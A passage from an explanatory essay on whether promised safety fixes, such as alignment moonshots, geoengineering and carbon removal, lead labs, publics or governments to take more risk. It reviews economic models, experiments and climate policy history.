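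Shortcuts make the problem worse. Nobody can record every neuron in a large brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then applying the result to mammals. The critic worries that researchers will use machine learning to fill whatever gaps remain. Finding something that makes a model work is easier than finding out what a human brain does, so each patch could make the emulation more capable but less human. Leaving out learning would be safer, but it would produce a frozen copy that can do little more than existing AI.

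The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would hasten AGI by only about a day, mainly because neuroscience has contributed so little to recent AI. The critic replies that brain research has given AI developers little because it has not yet got very far. The two positions are closer than they look. If emulation is as distant as the memo suggests, the research will do little good or harm before AGI. The research could help only if it goes well, but that would also increase the danger of hastening AGI.

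Replying to the critic, Byrnes accepted the argument against projects that aim at complete human emulations but defended one part of them, the mapping of neural wiring. In Byrnes's view, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning method, which AI developers would want to copy. Innate drives such as loneliness and compassion come from a few thousand small, odd groups of neurons deep in the brain. Scientists work out roughly ten of these groups a year, so understanding them all would take centuries at the present rate. A wiring diagram of the whole brain would show which groups to study first. Byrnes argues that it would reveal little new about the cortex, because small studies have already examined that in detail.

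Supporters hope that knowing how evolution made people care about one another would help designers choose what to reward in an AI. Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, and point out that the cubic-millimetre maps made so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward and social behaviour. The critic doubts that research can explain what gives a mind its values without going into how intelligence works, and adds that people have often accepted a little acceleration of AI for the sake of safety, with bad results. Byrnes replies that past failures are a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, but not to reject them all.

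Byrnes has the stronger argument about wiring maps, because the distinction between drives and learning gives a specific reason to expect the maps to help alignment more than they help AI developers. But this is no longer a plan to upload anyone, and it would not be quick. Byrnes imagines a bare-bones human wiring diagram in about 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short.

### What the advocates promise

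Brain emulation is unlikely to produce trusted minds before AGI arrives, and its advocates mostly say so. Dalrymple made his predicted date conditional on unlimited funding and later gave up the project. Schons expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and expects it to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data. Such a brain would not be a copy of a researcher people had reason to trust. Schons took up the subject mainly in the hope of making AI safer, but is now "less certain" about that, given how quickly AI is developing. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, which publicised the 2025 report, also describes human emulation as probably a few decades off.

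The charge of overpromising therefore applies more to the idea of emulation than to the people working on it. Anyone who worried less about AGI because they thought uploaded researchers were coming would have had to ignore what Dalrymple, Schons and Byrnes had written.

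## Can safety work make people take more risk?

A moonshot could deliver everything its advocates promise and still leave people in as much danger as before, if companies reacted by building something riskier, as Casper expects. Economists distinguish several reactions like this, with different causes.

Moral hazard arises when somebody else will bear the harm. A bank that expects the government to rescue it may make riskier loans, although the loans are no safer. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a technology has become, or seems to have become, safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, but still bears the harm of a crash. Crowding out happens when one effort reduces the resources or support for another. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn that public money for alignment may just replace work that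 companies would have paid for themselves. ARIA avoided that mistake when it cancelled its plan to train AI systems that companies were about to build anyway.

Writers on climate engineering often call all of these moral hazard. Moral hazard in the strict sense has little to do with moonshots, because a safety proof doesn't shift the harm from a catastrophe onto anyone new. The main worry is risk compensation.

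In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, an effect known as risk compensation. According to Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. The evidence for a large effect seems strongest in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Trammell doesn't think the weak results rule out the effect, because drivers would obviously take more care if the law banned seat belts and every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest, and because habits may change too slowly for studies to detect. Drivers on ordinary roads therefore probably do compensate for safer cars, but only partly.

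### One lab, without competitors

Trammell's model shows how compensation could be much larger for AI. A lab chooses how capable an AI to deploy, C, where zero stands for the most capable AI that carries no risk of an existential catastrophe. People outside the lab have already done an amount S of safety work. The chance that everyone survives is

exp(−C/S)

which falls as the AI becomes more capable and rises with safety work. If everyone survives, the lab's payoff is C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the AI. If not, it gets nothing. Its expected payoff is therefore

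exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

The lab keeps raising C for as long as its payoff grows proportionally faster than its chance of survival shrinks. A small increase in capability raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. These balance when C + k = S, so the lab's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. The chance of survival is then

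exp(−1 + k/S)

As S grows, k/S shrinks. If the lab thinks life without the AI is worth something, k is positive, and more safety work *lowers* the chance of survival towards 37 per cent. If k is zero, the chance of survival is 37 per cent however much safety work anyone does.

Safety work can lead a lab to take more risk because it makes greater capability more attractive. Doubling safety work, S, lets the lab deploy an AI twice as capable at the same risk. A lab that has done little safety work has a lot to lose and not much to gain. As the possible gain grows, what the lab already has matters less by comparison, so it takes more risk.

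Capability probably can't rise without limit at any given time, so Trammell also considers a ceiling. The figures below are invented, with k = 1 and a ceiling of C = 3:

| Safety work actually done | Safety work the lab believes in | Capability it chooses | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 61% |
| 30 | 30 | 3 | 90% |
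| 2 | 4 | 3 | 22% |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 units cuts survival from 61 to 47 per cent. At that point the lab reaches the ceiling, and further safety work raises survival, though it takes 6 units to get back to 61 per cent. Trammell suggests that aviation followed a similar path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer and encouraged little extra recklessness. The ceiling may also explain the evidence on driving, because a commuter gains little from driving recklessly, while a NASCAR driver who goes slightly faster may win.

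In the last row the lab is falsely reassured. It believes there are 4 units of safety work when there are only 2, so it deploys an AI that it thinks gives a 47 per cent chance of survival, but the true chance is 22 per cent. The lab does badly even by its own standards, because its expected payoff is about 0.9, less than the 1 it would have had by staying at zero. When safety work really did rise from 2 to 4, survival fell, but the lab's expected payoff rose from about 1.2 to 1.9. Telling the lab the truth would raise survival from 22 to 61 per cent without any new safety technique, which is a good argument for tests that reveal danger.

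The result depends on the lab holding back out of fear. One reader of Trammell's post doubted that any company was doing so in 2024. If companies go as fast as they can regardless, they have no restraint to abandon, so safety work is simply good. Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected restraint to matter more once AI offered both enormous benefits and enormous risks. That time may be closer now. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, and that the heads of other leading American AI firms soon voiced support. These statements don't show that any company has slowed down, but a company that would slow down for fear of a catastrophe might also speed up again if the fear subsided.

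### The dangerous valley

The lab in Trammell's model accepts a lower chance of survival because it considers the benefits worth the risk. Other people bear the same risk without getting the same benefits, and Guest and colleagues base their "dangerous valley" on that difference.

Suppose deploying an AI would earn its developer $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost it $100 billion. Society would gain $20 billion from deployment and lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe. The developer will deploy once the risk is below 10 per cent, but society should want it to wait until the risk is below 0.2 per cent. Alignment work that reduced the risk from 30 per cent to 5 per cent would therefore lead the developer to deploy an AI that it would otherwise, rightly, have kept in the laboratory. The valley is the range between 10 and 0.2 per cent. Work that lowers the risk from above 10 per cent does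 harm if it stops in this range, but benefits everyone if it gets the risk below 0.2 per cent.

Guest and colleagues assume that the developer judges the risk fairly accurately. A developer that mistook a 30 per cent risk for a 5 per cent one would deploy anyway, so reducing the true risk to 5 per cent would be a clear gain. The valley is therefore a problem mainly with selfish but well-informed developers. The problem also depends on the developer being free to decide whether to deploy. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, which would let a regulator block a deployment that was worth the risk only to the company. They remain confident that alignment work can do a great deal of good if governments and funders deal with such problems.

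### Labs that compete

Competition gives labs another reason to use a safety improvement to increase performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. After a safety breakthrough, any given level of performance is less risky. Each company can accept the lower risk, or build a more powerful system to beat its rivals. If they all build more powerful systems, competition can eliminate the whole benefit.

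The exception is a company already performing as well as it practically can, which cannot trade the added safety for more performance. Oddly, this implies that safety research may help most when companies care least about safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, presents a related model of rival states with a similar condition, in which risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when the rivals are not yet deploying them.

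Modeling Cooperation considers it "highly unlikely" that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice. In the model, this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. Trammell's formula assumes the first condition, since doubling S always allows twice the capability at the same level of safety. Real techniques rarely work this way. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison may do nothing to control a system that runs a company, so it gives nobody a reason to deploy such a system.

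Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that labs offset part of a safety improvement by moving faster. In Gan's model, three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Racing takes them from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Gan borrowed both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the labs kept to the same pace, the risk would fall to 63 per cent. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tried, this speeding up cancelled between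 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain.

In the same model, a common limit on speed reduces risk much more than a safety requirement does. If every lab had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the labs would put all the rest into capability and the risk would still be about 54 per cent. A binding rule that slowed all three labs equally could reduce the risk to about 6 per cent without any extra computing power for safety. The model cannot show crowding out, because Gan fixes the labs' own safety effort in advance.

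Safety progress can also make it easier for competitors to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If both firms stay exactly level with it, they run no risk and their profits grow as fast as safety allows. Faster safety progress makes this restraint more attractive, so firms can sustain it under a wider range of conditions, though they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh also find that greater danger favours restraint. A safety advance therefore gives firms a reason to wait if they think it will soon be safe to go further, but a reason to race if it leads them to think the danger was never very great.

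### If only careful labs adopt it

According to a 2026 argument, safety research could help a reckless lab take the lead in AI. The argument assumes that careful labs develop AI more slowly than reckless ones, that reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that without regulation, careful labs will adopt more new safeguards. It also assumes that labs with better AI improve it faster, because the AI helps with the research and attracts investment. If all this is true, each safeguard slows the careful labs, and the leading lab would be most reckless when safety research is strong and regulation is weak.

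The argument's weakest claim is that caution slows a lab down, as the author more or less admits. One piece of evidence offered for it is that the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products. That suggests caution can lose a company customers, but it doesn't show that safety research slowed the company's development of AI. The author also acknowledges that the top labs have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety.

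Even a reckless lab would adopt a safety technique that made its AI follow instructions better. Guest and colleagues point out that alignment work often makes AI more useful, so companies already have strong commercial reasons to do it. The argument that reckless labs would reject safety techniques works only for safeguards that cost more than they earn, such as long tests before release.

If one lab slows down on its own initiative, its rivals may slow down too. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs nearly stops its capability research, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the total risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve. The labs in the model are all equally dangerous, so the result is less reassuring if the labs that keep going are more reckless than the one that slows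 down.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, suggests that a careful lab might not slow down alone. When the risk is high relative to the profit from further development, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If the firms are slow to learn of each other's decisions and each strongly suspects the other will never stop, both keep going until disaster. People seem to react similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A careful lab that fell behind might therefore stay in the race by dropping its safeguards, which would make nobody safer.

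The uneven-adoption argument supports regulation more strongly than it counts against safety research. Its author would prefer to increase funding for policy work without cutting research, and would move money from research only if necessary.

### Acting on a promise

No moonshot has yet produced a method that could slow a careful lab or move a selfish lab into the valley. Only the last case in the table, in which a lab acts on safety work that nobody has done, could apply now.

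An AI company seems unlikely to make that mistake, because its engineers know that no proof covers their models. A regulator or an investor might know less. Guest and colleagues point out that the valley also matters for regulators and for the public who put pressure on developers. Officials who overestimated the available safety could permit a deployment they would otherwise have blocked. To find out whether promises of a fix have influenced officials, one would have to look at the history of AI policy.

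A moonshot may also make a technology safer later, and someone who expects it to become much safer in five years ordinarily has a reason to wait until then. Trammell's model leaves this out because the lab in it decides only once.

The promise becomes dangerous when a lab has to commit early. Using the same invented figures, suppose a lab spends years building an AI with C = 3 because it expects safety work to reach 4 by the time the AI is ready. The breakthrough never comes, and safety work stays at 2. If the lab can still retreat to C = 1, survival is 61 per cent, just as it would have been without the promise, and the lab has only wasted money. If its investors or rivals make retreat impossible, survival is 22 per cent. So the harm depends as much on whether the lab can change its plans as on how badly it misjudged the research.

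If a moonshot begins to produce results, its design will affect how much extra risk people take in response. Trammell recommends work that improves the safety of moderately capable AI more than that of the most powerful systems, and work that reduces risk by more than people think. Provable safety fits neither recommendation well, because it is meant to make very powerful AI usable and its boldest advocates have described it as more complete than it is.

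But the bounds that guaranteed safe AI relies on could also limit compensation. Suppose the law required a 99 per cent chance of survival. In Trammell's model, a lab with S = 2 could then raise its capability, C, to only about 0.02. Doubling its safety work would let it raise C to about 0.04, but the risk could still be no higher than 1 per cent. Tegmark's proposal to outlaw AGI without quantitative safety bounds would have this effect if the bounds were correct and every lab had to obey them.

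## Has the hope of climate engineering weakened emissions cuts?

Climate researchers have spent years studying whether the hope of a technical fix, through solar geoengineering or carbon removal, weakens the hard policy of cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management, would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, perhaps with fine particles spread high in the atmosphere. It would probably be cheap and fast, but it would not remove greenhouse gases and might disturb rainfall. Nobody has tried it at a scale that would affect the climate. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it. People already remove about two billion tonnes a year, according to Balsillie Papers' *Scaling Up Carbon Removal*, but almost all of that comes from planting trees and managing land. Machines that filter the gas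 out of the air contribute very little so far.

Mitigation deterrence, which many climate researchers call moral hazard, happens when the prospect of either fix delays or weakens emissions cuts. Opponents of solar geoengineering often cite it as a reason against even researching the technology, so it matters whether the effect is real.

### Citizens who hear about a fix

*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) is probably the most careful test of whether people relax about a problem when they hear about a fix. Its preregistered analysis covered 2,284 American adults. Some read a short text about solar geoengineering, others about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and others about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's focus on the climate. Participants earned up to 30 pence in a quiz, which they could keep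 or give to a climate charity or another charity. The researchers also recorded who clicked on a climate petition, how strongly people supported a carbon tax and whether they intended to reduce their own emissions.

Of the people who read about solar geoengineering, 15.4 per cent gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.8 per cent of those who read about racism. Their average support for a carbon tax was 3.71 and 3.80 respectively on a five-point scale. None of the five measures differed by more than chance could explain. The researchers could also rule out a change of five percentage points or more in the share who gave to the climate charity. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because they could not rule out a fall of two or three points, which would still matter when only 15 per cent give.

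In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that reading balanced information about solar geoengineering didn't change average support for cutting emissions among 2,509 US residents. If anything, readers were more inclined to see climate change as a daunting problem that can't be solved without cuts.

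In the largest study, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner showed about 340,000 Facebook users advertisements for a big American environmental charity and counted how many responded. In June 2018 they compared advertisements about solar geoengineering with similar ones about clean technology or climate action. About 2 per cent of users "liked" the charity's page, and mentioning geoengineering made no consistent difference. In 2019 they invited other users to sign up for the charity's newsletter, which takes more effort than liking a page. Among liberals, 2.06 per cent signed up after an advertisement about cutting emissions, but only 0.89 to 1.32 per cent did so after one about carbon removal or solar geoengineering. Sign-ups also fell among moderates, though less reliably for solar geoengineering, while the change among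 conservatives was too small to distinguish from chance.

False reassurance doesn't explain the newsletter result very well. Some advertisements presented the fix as a way to avoid cutting emissions, while others told readers not to let it distract them. Both versions lowered sign-ups. Among liberals, the warning about solar geoengineering produced fewer sign-ups than the advertisement promoting it. If false reassurance were the cause, the warning should have produced more. It seems more likely that readers found the subject off-putting or less interesting than emissions cuts.

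Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo found a similar pattern in an unplanned analysis. People who read about ordinary emissions cuts reported a stronger intention to reduce their own emissions (3.45 out of 5) than people who read about solar geoengineering (3.25). But people who read about racism scored 3.29, so the geoengineering text probably did no harm. It may have lacked the motivating effect of a text about emissions cuts. A fix can therefore reduce support for a cause without reassuring anybody, if it draws attention away from a more motivating message.

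However, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for emissions cuts, by an amount that depended on how it was described. The word "balanced" in the titles of the newer studies therefore matters, because an oil company has no obligation to describe geoengineering that way. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* (2019), Wagner and Merk called the crowding out of emissions cuts "clearly real" and expected vested interests to exploit it. Their Facebook results give little support for crowding out, at least among the public, and don't test whether vested interests will exploit it.

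### When the fix frightens people

In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) tested how people behave when others might use a fix, rather than when they only read about one. They had 120 students play a game in groups of three. In each round, a player had 100 tokens, worth real money, and could invest some in protecting the group from a coming disaster. A selfish player would do best by keeping the tokens and letting the others pay.

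After five rounds, about half of the students could also deploy solar geoengineering for free once everyone had invested. It gave only partial protection. Players wanted different amounts of it, but the largest amount anyone chose applied to everybody.

In the first five rounds, students with and without geoengineering invested about 48 tokens each. In the last ten, those without it invested an average of 32.6 tokens and those with it invested 41. Investment usually declines as such games go on, but geoengineering slowed the decline, probably because players feared what others would do with it. They ended up with about 25 per cent more geoengineering than was best for the group, mostly because the player who wanted the most decided for everyone. The others could give that player less reason to intervene by investing more in protection at the start.

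Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, then made geoengineering risky. They had 104 students play in groups of four, and a group that contributed 100 tokens avoided all damage. If a group fell short, any member could deploy geoengineering, which either prevented all the damage or cost everyone all their remaining tokens. The players knew the odds before they contributed.

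| Chance that geoengineering works | Average group contribution (tokens) | Groups that reached 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering available | 78 | 8% |
| 10% | 95 | 39% |
| 30% | 92 | 33% |
| 50% | 93 | 36% |
| 90% | 65 | 8% |

People did more to avoid needing geoengineering when it was risky. When it was 90 per cent likely to work, the average contribution was 16 per cent lower than in the game without geoengineering. That fall was not statistically significant, but with only 36 group results, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The standard economic model, which assumes selfish players who are indifferent to risk, predicted that they would contribute nothing at those odds.

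These games therefore give little support to the idea that fixes generally lead people to make less effort. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that people make less effort when they think a fix is almost certain to work and unlikely to hurt them.

### When people expect others to slacken

*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) tested whether a leader might hold back a useful technology because they expect citizens to slacken, even if citizens don't. The other experiments had left this out.

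*Climate Games* (2024), by the same researchers, describes the game. Four online players acted as citizens with 100 tokens each. A disaster would take everything unless they contributed 160 tokens between them, or 40 each. A fifth player, the policymaker, had 60 tokens at stake but couldn't contribute any. The policymaker learned the chance that geoengineering would work, from 10 to 90 per cent, and decided whether to use it. Using it was free and did no harm if it failed. The citizens then decided how much to contribute, knowing whether the policymaker had used geoengineering but not the odds or whether it had worked.

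The citizens contributed the same amount either way. In a second experiment, the researchers withheld even the range of possible odds from half the citizens, leaving them free to be wildly optimistic, and still found no meaningful difference in contributions. But the policymakers evidently expected a difference, since 99 per cent of them used geoengineering at the best odds and only 39 per cent at the worst.

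Their caution would have made sense if they had been right about the citizens. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the citizens have a 90 per cent chance of raising enough if the policymaker leaves geoengineering alone, but only a 70 per cent chance if the policymaker uses it. With geoengineering that has a 10 per cent chance of working, the group's chance of escaping disaster is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73

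which is worse than 0.9. With geoengineering that has a 90 per cent chance of working, it is 0.97. So a policymaker who expects slackening should withhold a long shot and use a near certainty, which is roughly what the players did.

If the citizens don't slacken, withholding the long shot is a mistake, and a more serious one when the main plan is less likely to work. In the invented example, withholding it lowers the chance of escape only from 91 to 90 per cent. If the citizens had just an even chance of succeeding by themselves, withholding it would lower the chance of escape from 55 to 50 per cent. *Moral Hazard Study* (Baiman, 2022) quotes a passage from the original paper reporting that the policymakers' caution made groups less likely to avert disaster in simulations.

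It is unclear how far this applies to real governments. Baiman, writing on a mailing list about carbon removal, pointed out that in the game geoengineering either works completely or does nothing, and can't backfire. Wil Burns, a climate policy scholar who joined the discussion, doubted that real policymakers would describe geoengineering as neutrally as the experimenters did. The people playing policymaker were also ordinary online workers with less than a dollar at stake, and nobody lobbied them. Still, the game shows that people may believe in mitigation deterrence, and act on that belief, when it isn't happening.

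### Plans that count on removal

Antoan and colleagues concluded that worries about deterring emissions cuts shouldn't discourage research on solar geoengineering. In an online discussion, Olaf Corry objected that public opinion doesn't settle how governments make climate policy. He pointed out that a substantial majority of Americans already favour faster emissions cuts but haven't got them. Douglas MacMartin agreed that opinion surveys have limits, but doubted that people would treat solar geoengineering as permission to stop cutting emissions, any more than they treat airbags as permission to run red lights.

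Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* that researchers disagree about whether the prospect of carbon removal weakens emissions cuts mainly because they study different things. Some study whether individuals' support for cuts falls when they hear about a fix, while others study how companies and governments use the prospect of removal. Carton and colleagues think the studies of individuals leave out too much politics and economics to be of much value.

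All four of them also helped write Markusson, Buck and colleagues' *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, which introduces a set of case studies of carbon removal in Europe. In Denmark, Inge-Merete Hougaard examined plans for biochar, a kind of charcoal that farmers can mix into soil to store carbon. Biochar's surprisingly large role in Danish climate policy lets the country keep its intensive livestock farming, but producers would have to expand enormously to supply that much. If they can't, the animals will have kept producing emissions that nothing offsets.

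Petrochemical companies describe machines that capture carbon from the air as a future source of raw material for plastics, in place of oil. This lets them avoid explaining how they would make less plastic. In the European Union, agricultural and biomass businesses lobbied over climate targets that don't fully separate carbon removals from emissions cuts. Some of the resulting rules allow carbon stored in forests and soils to offset emissions from transport. In Switzerland, interviews with people involved in climate policy revealed little discussion of which emissions are truly unavoidable, although the answer determines how much removal the country needs.

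The people in these cases may be acting in good faith. Markusson and colleagues think deterrence can emerge from many separate decisions that each seem reasonable to the person making them. A Danish official who includes biochar in a plan may sincerely want to reduce emissions.

The case studies are much better evidence of how deterrence could work than of how much of it has happened. Nobody knows what Denmark would have done about its livestock if biochar didn't exist, and the farmers might have won anyway with another argument. The British case is a warning about the future, because the market for biochar credits there has barely begun without an agreed way to measure the carbon. All the cases are European, and the researchers were looking for deterrence when they chose them.

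The argument from net-zero accounting is harder to dismiss. As of February 2024, pledges to reach net zero covered nearly 90 per cent of national emissions, according to Markusson and colleagues. A country can meet such a pledge while still emitting, provided it removes an equal amount. For example, a hypothetical country might emit 100 million tonnes a year and promise net zero by 2050. If its planners expect to remove 30 million tonnes a year by then, they need to cut emissions only to 30 million. If removal reaches just 10 million, the country will still be adding 20 million tonnes a year, even after making every planned cut. This can happen without any citizen feeling reassured, so an experiment on citizens can find no effect even when the expectation of removal has deterred planners from deeper cuts.

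Climate models give planners some encouragement to count on future carbon removal. Most of the scenarios in which warming stays near 1.5 degrees include a lot of it, and in many, the world removes more carbon than it emits later in the century. C2G's *Carbon Removal* describes the models as full of imagined ways of taking carbon out of the air. Removal now totals two billion tonnes a year, about a twentieth of what the world emits.

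Estimates of the total damage are very uncertain. Markusson's *Beyond doing both* cites work by Duncan McLaren and by Neil Grant and colleagues for the claim that deterrence could push warming 0.3 to 1.5 degrees past the 1.5-degree limit. These figures don't measure what deterrence has done so far, and they depend on assumptions about how much carbon removal planners will count on, how much of it will replace emissions cuts, and how much will never be delivered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 degrees, so emissions at the present rate would take roughly 17 years to add 0.3 degrees and about 80 years to add 1.5. The lower figure is believable, but the upper one would require removal to displace cuts on a vast scale for most of the century and then largely fail.

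### Separate targets

If the problem is that planners can substitute removals for emissions cuts, governments can forbid it. In *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025) suggest requiring cuts and removals at the same time, with a separate target for each. They think this could help prevent removals from weakening cuts while allowing removal to grow, and that combining removal with rapid cuts would bring net zero closer.

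Suppose the invented country falls behind, and in 2040 its emissions are on course to be 50 million tonnes in 2050 instead of 30 million. With a single net target, the government can balance the plan by raising the removal it expects in 2050 from 30 to 50 million tonnes. This requires no extra spending in 2040, and the minister responsible will have retired before anyone can check whether the removal happened. With separate targets for cuts and removal, the country would still miss its target for cuts, however much removal it expected.

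Even with separate targets, a government can choose a weak target for cuts because it expects removal to do the rest. For that reason, several researchers in the European case studies also want stricter rules about which emissions count as unavoidable. Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce (2023) consider the debate too theoretical and offer practical advice to countries and companies in *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions*. Good intentions don't seem to be enough, since Markusson and colleagues found that officials often answered warnings about deterrence by saying that "we need to do both", and then carried on as before.

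### Would the same thing happen with AI?

An alignment moonshot could deter a pause, as carbon removal may deter emissions cuts, but only if someone who would otherwise have restricted AI expected the moonshot to work in time. There would also have to be a way to count the expected fix in place of the restriction, as net-zero plans count removal in place of emissions cuts.

The two cases differ most on the last condition. The trade is possible on paper for carbon dioxide because a tonne is the same whether a factory doesn't emit it or a forest absorbs it. AI risk has no such unit, so no regulator could count provable safety expected in 2032 as an offset for a more dangerous model deployed today. Something similar could develop, though, if regulators began to approve systems based on safety methods that their developers had promised but not finished.

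Another difficulty for the comparison is how much people believe the fix will work. In the games, only a fix with a 90 per cent chance of working seemed to reduce anybody's effort, and a moonshot is by definition unlikely to succeed. A moonshot should reassure officials very little if they judge the odds accurately, but they might not, especially if they have heard only from enthusiasts.

The encouraging results may not carry over to AI either. Students in the games contributed more because they feared that another player would use geoengineering and harm them. A research programme on proofs or brain scans doesn't threaten anybody in that way. It is more like carbon removal, which attracts planners because most people regard it as harmless. The nearest equivalent to the games would be a company announcing that it would soon release a superhuman system because it trusted an untested safety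 method, which might alarm governments into acting.

Carbon removal can work after the emissions have happened, so a government can emit now and promise to clean up later, but alignment has to work before anyone deploys a system that could do irreversible harm. A company can still promise to have the fix ready in time, but if advanced AI is only a few years away, the people who made that promise will probably still be in their jobs when the fix is needed.

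The European cases suggest which kind of research an AI company would be most likely to use as an excuse. Farmers and plastics manufacturers favoured forms of carbon removal that let them continue much as before. Similarly, an AI company would find its own alignment team a more useful excuse than Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace neural networks with verified code. A plan to replace its products with emulated researchers would be even less useful.

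In the experiment by Andrews and colleagues, players refused to use geoengineering because they believed it would make others complacent, when it would not have. That was plainly a mistake in the game, where geoengineering was free and harmless. Critics of moonshots may make a similar mistake if they refuse to fund one because they wrongly expect it to make others complacent. A moonshot uses money and people, and some may be dangerous, so a funder could have good reasons to refuse. But a funder who refuses because of complacency needs evidence that others would become complacent.

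Separate targets would be fairly easy to adopt for AI. A government could fund moonshots while setting limits on AI that don't depend on unfinished research. Tegmark's proposal to outlaw AGI without quantitative safety bounds works this way, since a developer could comply only with a bound that already exists.

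## When have promised technical fixes delayed hard choices?

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre in Tennessee, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965. He meant it as praise, though people usually use it as criticism. *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) argues that social problems are hard because solving one means persuading many people to change how they behave, and that engineers can sometimes avoid the need for this persuasion. A safer car protects people who keep driving drunk, and a woman has to decide only once to use an intrauterine device, but every day to take the pill. Weinberg's boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had done more for peace than the religious leaders who urged people to love their neighbours.

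Weinberg admitted that fixes are often temporary and tend to replace one social problem with another. He wrote that technology would never replace social reform but could "buy time" for it. Sometimes a society needs time most. A government that gains ten years from a fix can use them for reform or stop worrying about the problem, and Weinberg didn't explain what would make it do one or the other.

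Weinberg also had a stake in the answer. His laboratory was working on nuclear plants that would turn seawater into fresh water, and he wanted the government to set laboratories like his to work on social problems. He had little doubt that huge nuclear desalting plants would be built on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years. They weren't, although desalination later spread by other means. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, describes how hard he worked to popularise the idea. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he was cautious about feasibility when writing for social scientists and more optimistic with engineering graduates, and he proposed a national strategy of technological fixes to the 1968 presidential candidates.

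### Five rounds of climate promises

McLaren and Markusson argue in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (2020) that governments largely wasted any time that technical promises bought for climate policy. They divide the history into five phases, according to how governments expressed their goal. Many of the promises involved carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide at a power station or factory and stores it underground.

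| Goal and summit | Main promises | Policies of the time | Results by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise greenhouse gases (Rio, 1992) | Nuclear power, larger forests, energy efficiency | Britain obliged electricity companies to support nuclear and renewable power | Britain completed one more nuclear plant |
| Cut emissions by a percentage (Kyoto, 1997) | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture | A British climate levy and European emissions trading | Some efficiency and fuel switching, hardly any carbon capture |
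| Limit the concentration of carbon dioxide (Copenhagen, 2009) | Carbon capture, including at plants that burn crops or wood | Britain's 2008 climate law, and grants and competitions for carbon capture | Very little carbon capture |
| Stay within a total carbon budget (Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012) | Removing carbon dioxide later, mainly by burning plants and burying the carbon | British carbon budgets covering five years each | Very little removal by that method |
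| Limit warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees (Paris, 2015) | Many kinds of carbon removal, perhaps solar geoengineering | National targets for net zero | Most of the methods still unproven |

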